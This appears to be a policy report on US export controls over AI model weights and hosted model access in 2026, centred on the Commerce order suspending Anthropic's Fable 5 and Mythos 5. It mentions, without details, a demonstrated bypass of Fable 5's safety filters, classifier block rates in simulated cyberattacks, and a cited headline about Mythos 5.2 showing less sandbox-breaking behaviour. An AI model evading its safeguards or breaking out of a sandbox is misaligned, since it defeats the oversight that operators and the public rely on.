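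Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. Agencies have some freedom over enforcement, and the GAO had accepted similar arguments before. For example, when the Education Department gave student borrowers a year's grace from the penalties for missed payments, the borrowers still owed the money and interest kept accruing. The GAO found that Commerce had gone further by treating the entire AI Diffusion Rule as though it no longer existed. Commerce had also claimed that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to describe the policy as an internal matter.

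The GAO can't order an agency to enforce a rule, so BIS carried on as before. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case. It also warned of complications under General Prohibition 10, which forbids companies to deal in items when they know an export violation has occurred.

A developer that sent covered weights to a Polish company without a licence in August 2025 would have done so after BIS publicly said that the requirement would not be enforced. A later administration might still have taken a different view at any time until August 2030. The BIS statement would have made prosecution somewhat harder, but a cautious lawyer could not have called the transfer lawful.

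BIS meanwhile worked on a replacement. Its spring 2025 regulatory agenda included rescinding "portions" of the rule and creating a more streamlined framework, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). In February 2026, BIS sent a draft titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House budget office, which reviews major regulations before publication.

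The formal repeal came with the remote access rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster reports that the new rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including classification 4E091 and several licence exceptions. BIS kept the wide jurisdiction over foreign-made chips and an exception that helps companies manufacture and store advanced chips, but neither provision controls weights.

### What still applies to closed weights

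With 4E091 gone, the weights of an ordinary closed model presumably belong in EAR99, the category for items that are subject to the EAR but not listed on the Commerce Control List. Exporters can send most EAR99 items to most places without a licence. A model built for a specialised military purpose might still fall under an entry on that list, or under the State Department's arms controls.

The developer also has to consider who will use the model and for what. For example, it needs a licence if it knows that the recipient will use the weights to develop chemical or biological weapons, or that they are for the military intelligence services of China, Russia or certain other countries. It must also check the Entity List, because exports to a listed company may need a licence even if the item is otherwise uncontrolled. These duties continue after delivery, so a Danish company that received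 American weights would need permission to pass them to a listed company in Dubai.

Separately, Treasury Department sanctions bar Americans from most dealings with listed people and companies, and with some entire countries, such as Iran and North Korea. These sanctions apply even when BIS does not require a licence.

None of this would hinder an American company that wants to send weights to a Danish hospital. An is-informed letter is a less predictable risk, because BIS can send one without publishing it or inviting comments first. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports that the June 2026 letter to Anthropic never appeared in the Federal Register, and that it reportedly relied on the controls on military intelligence uses, although it applied to every foreign person.

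US law therefore contains no standing licence requirement for closed weights, but BIS can impose one on a developer by letter. Suppose the Danish defence ministry signs a five-year contract for a sealed deployment, with a new version of the model every six months. Each delivery is a separate export. The first two require no paperwork at BIS, but BIS then sends the developer a letter requiring a licence for further deliveries. The ministry still has the second version on its machines, but it can't get the third until BIS grants a licence. When it signed the contract, it had no published criteria for judging this risk.

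Denmark is arguably worse off after the repeal. The AI Diffusion Rule had put it on a published list of countries whose companies could receive the most advanced weights if they met published conditions. BIS could also have overridden that with a letter, but Danish officials would at least have had a published rule to cite. Poland has clearly gained, since it no longer faces a presumption of denial.

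### Published weights

The EAR do not apply to published information, including model weights that a developer has made available to the public without restricting their redistribution. This exclusion predates the AI Diffusion Rule and still applies after that rule's repeal.

The exclusion means that legality can depend on how a developer releases the weights. An American developer that sends weights privately to a company on the Entity List may break the law. If it instead posts the same file on a public website, the company can download it, and the EAR do not treat that as a controlled export. Published weights are excluded because a licence requirement makes little sense for something that anyone can obtain.

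The exclusion for published weights doesn't cover a model shared only among partner countries. If a developer gave its weights to 20 allied governments on condition that they kept them secret, each transfer would be a private export for which BIS could require a licence. The exclusion protects a partner's access only if the developer publishes the weights, which would also make them available to China. The developers of the most capable closed models are trying to avoid that.

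### Proposals in Congress

Congress's main proposals on AI exports at the end of 2026 concerned chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a push in both parties to put tighter chip controls into the year-end defence bill, shortly after Democrats won majorities in both houses.

*US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes the three bills closest to this subject, none of which, by its account, would require a licence for model weights. The AI OVERWATCH Act would make Commerce notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China, so that Congress could block them. A House committee advanced it by 42 votes to 2 in January. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, covers rented computing power. The draft FRONTIER Act would set federal safety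 standards for powerful models.

A federal safety law could still affect what partners receive. If it made developers responsible for safeguards throughout a model's life, they might hesitate to hand over weights that a customer could alter. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for mandatory rules on how companies develop and deploy the most advanced models. The firm considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because different parties control the new Congress and the White House.

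BIS could also restore an entry similar to 4E091 without a new statute. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises Commerce to maintain the control list, and BIS created 4E091 under that authority. BIS could act quickly, since it used an interim final rule both to create the entry and to remove it.

### Are model weights speech?

A new control might face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should still include First Amendment protections.

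The argument that weights are speech draws on an older dispute about encryption. In the 1990s, export rules required a licence before an American could post certain encryption programs on the internet. Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to publish such programs for his students, sued the government. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Supporters can say much the same about weights. Researchers publish them so that colleagues can test their claims, and study them to learn how a model works. Requiring the government's permission first would be a prior restraint, which American courts view with particular suspicion.

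The opposing argument is that weights are too different from source code for the comparison to work. People write source code that other people can read, whereas an algorithm produces weights, and nobody can learn much by reading through a trillion of them, although researchers can extract some information with special tools. On this view, a weights file is closer to a machine than to a book, and customers want it for what it does.

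The government might win even if a court decided that weights are speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. BIS could similarly argue that it only wants to stop people from using the model for cyberattacks or weapons and has no interest in the ideas in a weights file. The court would then ask whether the restriction serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary, a test the government often passes in national security cases.

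Much would depend on how the licensing system worked. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor to decide promptly, to go to court itself if it wanted to ban a film, and to bear the burden of proof there. Export licensing looks different because the applicant has to persuade BIS, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the agency's decisions from the usual court review. An unpublished letter would be even harder to reconcile with the *Freedman* safeguards.

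The speech argument is strongest for a developer that wants to publish its weights. It is much weaker for the transfers that partner countries usually want, in which a company delivers a secret file to one paying customer under a contract that forbids sharing it, because this is not obviously communication with the public. 4E091 applied only to closed models, so it might have survived a challenge that would defeat a licence requirement for open ones. A partner government could not easily bring the case itself, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. It would have to rely on an American developer, which might have commercial reasons not to sue its own government.

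## Can Washington stop foreigners from using a hosted model?

In practice Washington can, and it has done so once. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The company switched both models off for everyone that evening, and Fable 5 stayed off until 1 July. It is much less clear that Commerce had the legal power to do this. People who use a hosted model receive text, not the weights, and no court has decided whether such access counts as an export.

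### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. They share the same underlying model. The company sold Fable 5 to the public with filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

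News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter telling Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement would last until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. It also covered deemed exports, so Anthropic's foreign employees in California lost access along with its customers in Europe.

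The category "foreign person" includes everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as organisations not incorporated in the United States. It covers both a French student in Boston and the British Ministry of Defence.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to set up nationality checks. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

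Lutnick could act this quickly because he used an is-informed letter, which BIS had previously used to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Such letters skip public comment and much of the government's internal review. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that this letter had not gone through an interagency process and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). The Commerce Department could therefore impose the licence requirement alone in an afternoon, although the State, Defense and Energy departments would normally also have reviewed any application to export under it.

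Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

### The dispute over Fable 5's safeguards

Lutnick cited legal provisions in the letter but gave no reason for the restrictions. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public account of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the weakness was serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

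Kessler told the House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model". He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, which exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if the government recalled every model on such grounds, no developer could release a new one. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

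Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing Amazon's report with the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models had found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, Commerce was denying allied users an ability that a Chinese developer already offered.

Outsiders can't fully check either account. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in calling the weakness minor, and Commerce has not published its assessment. Anthropic and the government were already fighting in court because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, which is odd if those abilities were the only concern.

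Some lawyers still side with the government. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argues that officials who fear a dangerous capability is reaching foreigners should stop the transfer first and debate the technical merits afterwards. On this view, a short ban might be a sensible precaution even if the fear later proves exaggerated. That reasoning justifies the first few days of the ban better than the third week.

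### How Commerce lifted the controls

Commerce loosened the restrictions in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of 26 June in which Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". He dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees, and for organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees. He left Fable 5 restricted and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

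Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. Commerce could name the organisations that would use Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to:

- detect and address security risks proactively
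- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if "circumstances change", which leaves the department a great deal of room.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June to the evening of 12 June | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
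| Evening of 12 June to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Organisations on Commerce's list, as Anthropic restored their access |
| From 1 July | The public, with stricter filters | Approved US organisations, with others under discussion |

The last row shows that a partner can still lack access to a model after the licence requirement ends. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give foreign partners access to Mythos 5, but it said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on which partners to admit.

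Fable 5 had also changed by the time it returned. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also stops harmless requests more often during routine programming and passes them to the older Opus 4.8. A foreign software company that had tested Fable 5 on 11 June would have had to test it again in July.

Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators early access to unreleased models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assign its own staff to work with the evaluators, and set aside computing power for their tests.

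Washington may be able to restrict foreign access next time without sending a letter. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can voluntarily show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow that path. OpenAI had already limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners in June at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the process was not "optimal". For a foreign customer, a request that the developer obeys has the same effect as an order, and leaves even less to challenge in court.

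### What has Anthropic exported?

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. When one of them asked Fable 5 to repair some code, the request went to a server, which ran the model and sent back text. The weights stayed on the server. To require a licence for this, Commerce has to identify something that Anthropic exported to Canada, which could be the weights, the text, or the use of the model itself.

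The weights fit export law best. Rozenshtein describes them as the actual technology, and a foreigner who receives a copy has clearly received the model. But Legion's developers never received the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected only foreign employees at Anthropic. Rozenshtein warns that it might have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the weakness.

A model's answers do cross the border. US law defines "technology" broadly, as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Rozenshtein thinks that some answers arguably qualify, for example if they help someone use controlled software for cyberattacks. On this theory, an answer that helps repair a legal database would not concern BIS, but it could require a licence for the cyberattack instructions, just as it could if an American engineer emailed them to Vancouver.

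This would cover only a small share of answers, but Commerce restricted all of them. To justify that, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too unreliable to block the dangerous ones, so only a complete ban was safe. The legal question then depends on disputed facts about the safeguards. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce also never identified the controlled items that the models were supposedly necessary for. Lutnick's letter was about the models and did not mention their answers.

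Commerce therefore seems to have treated use of the model as the export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 Harvard Law Review blog post, is the most detailed analysis of that position and argues that it is a considerable stretch.

For foreigners inside the United States, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer sees none of the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS had also advised for years that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export.

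The Harvard Law Review post predicts that Commerce will rely on the risk of distillation, in which a customer reproduces much of a model by querying it. If customers can do this, access starts to resemble a slow transfer of the model. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek of extracting its models' abilities this way.

The post answers this by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed export rule leaves out object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the mere chance that a customer might distil a model shouldn't make every use of it a release.

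The comparison is sound, but the exclusion of object code applies only to people inside the United States, because sending a program to Canada is an export whether or not anyone can read it. The exclusion would therefore help a Canadian in San Jose more than one in Vancouver. The developer in Vancouver can argue more simply that Anthropic didn't send any software at all. Distillation might justify a ban on customers who collect answers in bulk or train rival models, but Legion's developers were doing neither.

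A stronger argument comes from the purpose of export controls. A foreign intelligence service that wants to find flaws in an American power grid doesn't need to own a model if it can use one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) similarly argues that the most strategically relevant risks come from use rather than possession. If BIS can control only possession, its rules will leave out much of what makes these models dangerous.

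That is a good reason for BIS to have the power, but it doesn't show that Congress has granted it. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both objected that Congress would hardly need the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had this power, and WilmerHale later made the same objection to the remote access rule. The objection isn't conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, but it doesn't help Commerce's case.

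### The powers that Lutnick cited

Even if access is an export, Commerce needs a legal basis for requiring a licence. Lutnick cited two.

Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give this fear some factual basis. But it says that using the section to impose a worldwide requirement, covering every foreign person whatever their purpose, is "without precedent". Commerce could reply that a Chinese agency might evade a narrower ban by opening an account through a front company in Denmark. That risk would justify checks on unknown Danish companies, but it is a poor reason to deny the Danish government access.

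The other provision, from the Export Control Reform Act, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It seems a better fit for a worldwide order because it isn't aimed at particular countries' spies. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that Commerce had never used it before, so there is little precedent for how far it extends.

Other powers might not have worked any better. The control list entry for model weights, 4E091, was still law in June 2026, as the Government Accountability Office had found a month before the letter. The Harvard Law Review post dismisses the control list because it says BIS rescinded the entry in May 2025. But the entry would not have helped Commerce much, because it covered weights and BIS had deliberately left hosted access out of the rule.

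Sanctions law reaches further in that the Treasury already uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to bar Americans from supplying some cloud-based services to Russia. But the Act prohibits controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

As a more orderly alternative, Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical features that worry it, it could publish them in a temporary category of the control list, so that every developer knows in advance which models are affected. A partner government could then check whether the model it wanted to buy fell within the category. It still might not get the licence, and publishing the category would not settle whether hosted access is an export.

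### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, DC. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. In its complaint, Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials.

The case ended within two weeks. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. No other court appears to have ruled on whether hosted access is an export. The remote access rule of November 2026 doesn't settle that question either, because BIS wrote it as a control on chips.

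The question could easily stay open for years. An order can do most of its damage before a judge considers the arguments, and Commerce can end the case by lifting the order. The company with the most at stake may also prefer to negotiate. A developer that wants its model back online next week, and the government's goodwill for its next one, has little reason to spend a year establishing a principle in court. Anthropic was not a party to Legion's suit, and while the case was pending it told reporters that it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter.

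So Commerce's weak legal position does little to protect a foreign ministry. Anthropic complied within hours with an order it considered unjustified, because refusing meant risking criminal penalties on the chance that a court would later agree with the company. Any other American provider would probably do the same.

### Who lost service, and for how long

Every customer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lost access on 12 June. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Users of Anthropic's own website and API got Fable 5 back on 1 July, after almost 19 days, and those using it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer. Even the American organisations that Commerce cleared first went without Mythos 5 for two weeks.

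The cut-off also interrupted defensive work. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate security research.

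Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Plaintiffs who want an injunction have to show serious harm, so some of this wording was probably chosen to meet that requirement. Legion could have had Fable 5 for at most three days, and Anthropic's older models were still available. But Legion also argued more generally in its complaint that AI advances so quickly that a company that falls behind while its competitors keep working can't catch up.

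The June suspension was in some ways a mild test, because few customers can have built much on a three-day-old model and most could go back to the one they had used the week before. A hospital that had relied on one model for a year would be in a worse position. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that even switching models may require a new review of data handling, customer contracts and industry regulations. A customer can do some of this work in advance by keeping a second model tested and ready, but the US government can restrict that model too if it comes from an American provider.

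### What it would take to cut off only foreigners

To follow Lutnick's letter without disabling the models for everyone, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's location and legal status. Location is easier to establish, because an internet address usually shows roughly where a user is, though users can disguise it. But neither an internet address nor a payment card shows whether someone in Boston is a citizen, a permanent resident or a French student.

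To block foreigners, the provider would have to ask every user, including Americans, for a passport or residence card, link it to their account, and stop people from sharing accounts. Many Americans would dislike having to show a passport to use a chatbot.

Business customers are harder to screen because the provider often sees only the company's account, not the individual users. A law firm in Chicago might use Legion's software, which sends requests to Fable 5, and one of the firm's paralegals might be Brazilian. Anthropic doesn't know she exists, and Legion may not know her nationality, so the firm would have to check its own staff and pass the result along.

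Greenberg Traurig advises companies to look for every route by which foreign employees, contractors or affiliates could reach a restricted model. Some are easy to miss: a programming tool might switch to the newest model automatically, or an automated agent might send requests to a restricted model without anyone choosing to. The firm also recommends keeping records of when access was suspended and which model was used instead.

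A provider could build all of this, but not in a single evening. In its letter of 26 June, Commerce avoided most of the problem by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees. A provider that receives a similar order could likewise keep serving American organisations it has already vetted and suspend everyone else. This crude approach would exclude many ordinary Americans, but it would be much quicker than collecting millions of passports.

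Better checks would also have a drawback for partner countries. In June, the order hurt American customers too, and one of them sued within two weeks. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could weaken confidence in the US AI industry. If a provider could cut off only foreigners, Americans would have less reason to complain, and Washington might find it easier to leave such an order in place for months.

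Foreign governments could be cut off even without those checks, because a provider knows which governments it has contracts with, even if it may not know the nationality of an individual user. If Commerce ordered a provider to stop serving the Danish defence ministry, the provider could close that account in minutes without affecting other customers.

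## Which foreign users get the most restricted US models?

By early December 2026, a foreign company could apparently apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity, if it could show that it did legitimate security work. Anthropic decides which applicants to admit and consults the US government about those seeking the least restricted access. NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and Samsung were reportedly among those chosen for an earlier Mythos model, but Anthropic keeps most of the list secret. American organisations have generally received new versions first.

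### Two versions of one model

Like the pair released in June, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable uses classifiers, programs that check whether a request or an answer belongs to a forbidden category. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the classifiers block most biology research, penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and writing code that exploits a flaw. Opus 4.8 then answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers the biology ones.

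Anyone can use Fable, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. Both cost $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that the model reads) and $40 per million output tokens, so a foreign ministry that can afford Fable can also afford Mythos.

What a customer can do with a model depends heavily on its safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested another of its models, Opus 5.5, on ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each. With the ordinary public safeguards, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the safeguards for verified defenders, they stopped 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. With the safeguards for authorised attackers, known as red teams, they blocked nothing and the model completed 34. The model was the same each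 time, so saying that a country "has" an American model means little without saying which safeguards come with it.

With hosted access, a provider can change a customer's safeguards without sending the customer anything, so it can easily widen access and later narrow it. It can't do this if the customer has the weights, which gives Mythos's developer a strong reason to offer the model only through an API.

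### Who received Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview, the first model in the line, too disruptive for any existing safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It therefore gave the model only to about 50 partners in Project Glasswing.

On 2 June, Anthropic chose about 150 more organisations for Project Glasswing, based in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they work in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and that many are vendors whose code other organisations, including governments, rely on. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This standard favours large suppliers over organisations that serve only a small country. Estonia's grid operator serves fewer than 1.5 million people, so it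 would have been an unlikely candidate, though it might benefit when a supplier fixes software the operator uses.

Anthropic declined to name the new partners. SecurityWeek repeats a Financial Times report that they include Samsung, NATO, the American company Okta and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Quartz (2026) cites Reuters as saying that they include government organisations, and adds that Rubrik, an American data management company, identified itself as a partner. Neither report names a foreign bank as a partner, although fears about Mythos have centred partly on attacks against banks.

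Each organisation on the list had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. This may explain why press reports two weeks later still described the EU as seeking access to Mythos, even though ENISA was reportedly a partner. NATO's access also doesn't necessarily help its members. The Portuguese health ministry, for example, can't scan Portugal's software just because NATO can scan its own.

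There are reasonable grounds for secrecy, since attackers could use a published list to identify organisations that were finding flaws they had not yet fixed. But secrecy also prevents a partner government from checking how its utilities have fared compared with its neighbours'.

SK Telecom's reported access to Mythos 5 may have contributed to the June cut-off. Punto Informatico's *Leader politici vogliono usare i modelli di Anthropic* reports that sources told Wired that Commerce acted because Anthropic had given the model to the South Korean operator, which US officials believed had links to China. A spokesperson called the claim false. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* mentions reported US concern that a China-linked group had obtained access to Mythos 5. These accounts are unconfirmed and differ from the administration's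 public explanation, which cited a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. If the Wired account is right, a company in an allied country lost access partly because US officials distrusted its business connections, and every other foreign customer lost access too.

### The refusal to exempt G7 allies

The Commerce Department issued its order on 12 June, three days before G7 leaders met in Évian-les-Bains, France. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked Washington to exempt British citizens and companies. On 16 June, the New York Post reported that the administration would not make exceptions for G7 allies. An unnamed official told the Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical", because the restrictions existed to protect American technology (Human Events, *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic's most advanced*, 2026). *Trump rejects UK plea for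 Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that the answer to Britain was "zero chance".

The evidence for the refusal therefore comes from press reports, including an anonymous official's remarks to one newspaper, rather than from a published decision. Later events are consistent with a refusal, since no ally is known to have received an exemption before Commerce lifted the controls for everyone.

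American officials at the same summit were discussing a different arrangement, which would give selected "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss 'Trusted Partners' Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models* credits the Financial Times with the first report of the plan. Diplomats said several delegations had raised the idea, mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, around the opening dinner on 15 June. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. This doesn't contradict the Post's report, since Washington could refuse to exempt all of Britain and still consider approving a particular British bank.

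French President Emmanuel Macron complained that the United States could switch off AI models overnight, harming European companies and economies. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi, attending as a guest, argued that democracies need unrestricted access to the best models to protect their critical infrastructure. According to Punto Informatico, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that cyber defence tools should be available to every G7 country.

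The official's argument is fairly strong for Fable 5. If Washington believed that users could get around the filters, an exemption for Britain would have opened the model to almost 70 million people, and to anyone who could set up a company in London. The argument is much weaker for Mythos 5, which only a few selected organisations could use anyway.

Commerce soon approved Mythos 5 for specific organisations, starting with American ones. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) puts their number at more than 100. The Decoder's *Anthropic gets US approval to bring back Claude Mythos 5* says they operate and protect critical infrastructure. The approval covered their foreign employees, so an Indian engineer at an approved American utility could use Mythos 5, but a British government agency could not. Washington may have cared less about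 users' nationality than about having an American organisation to hold responsible for them.

Fable 5 became publicly available again worldwide on 1 July, so the refusal affected most British users for about two weeks. Foreign organisations that wanted Mythos 5 had to wait longer.

### Mythos after the June order

Anthropic next widened access on 21 August by making Mythos 5 available in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. It also promised to bring the model to its partners' cyber defence tools. Customers of such products get help finding and fixing flaws in their own code but can't use the model however they like. This limit lets Anthropic offer it to many more customers. By November, companies on its Enterprise plan could use Mythos 5.2 in Claude Security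 without the separate vetting for cybersecurity work.

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it offered direct access only to certain US organisations, for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Fable 5.1 became generally available the same day. Commerce's June order can't be the reason for the Mythos restriction, because its licence requirement had ended two months earlier.

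On 6 October, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program and opened the combined programme to many more applicants. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that all three of the programme's tiers include Mythos 5.1 and later models.

| Tier | What users may do | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigate incidents, analyse malware and confirm vulnerabilities | Security teams that protect their own organisation's systems, including government teams; smaller security firms; some individual researchers |
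| Red Team Access | The same, plus attacks on systems they have permission to test | Companies' and governments' own red teams; security testing firms |
| Specialized Access | The same, with the fewest blocks, on high-risk systems such as power grids, telecom networks and government administrative networks | A small group of organisations that Anthropic reviews together with the US government |

Help Net Security lists eligibility criteria about the applicant's work and none about nationality. In principle, a Danish hospital can apply for Defense Access and hear back within a few days. But if the Danish government wants the fewest blocks when it tests its own administrative networks, it needs the third tier, and the US government takes part in reviewing those applications. A foreign government is therefore more likely than a foreign hospital to need the US government's goodwill.

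Glasswing members moved into the third tier without a new review, but only for the models they already used. A foreign member that wants the next Mythos model may have to satisfy American reviewers again.

Anthropic requires customers to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. If a foreign defence ministry scans its own software, an American company could learn from the retained data which flaws the ministry hasn't fixed yet. Anthropic planned to let eligible companies store this data in cloud systems that they control. In the meantime, it exempted organisations that it had already approved to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 without data retention. A ministry outside those groups has to weigh the benefit of finding flaws against the risk of Anthropic holding a record of them.

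Anthropic then released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November to organisations in the cybersecurity and life sciences programmes. Anthropic reports that the model rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, against 81.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The gap is modest, and an ally is probably better off with Opus 5.5 under loosened safeguards than with Fable 5.2, whose filters block most of this work.

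On 30 November, American agencies gained a version of Mythos 5.2 that their foreign counterparts lack. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that verified public-sector security teams could use the model in AWS GovCloud (US), a part of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate. GovCloud is the first place where approved customers can use Mythos on work subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's controls on military technology. The announcement covers only US public-sector teams, so it doesn't extend to, for example, a British contractor that handles American weapons data.

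### OpenAI's tiers

In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request. Neither Sobhan nor The Decoder names the partners, so it is unclear how many, if any, were foreign. Unlike Anthropic with Mythos 5, OpenAI described the limit as a first stage before a full public launch.

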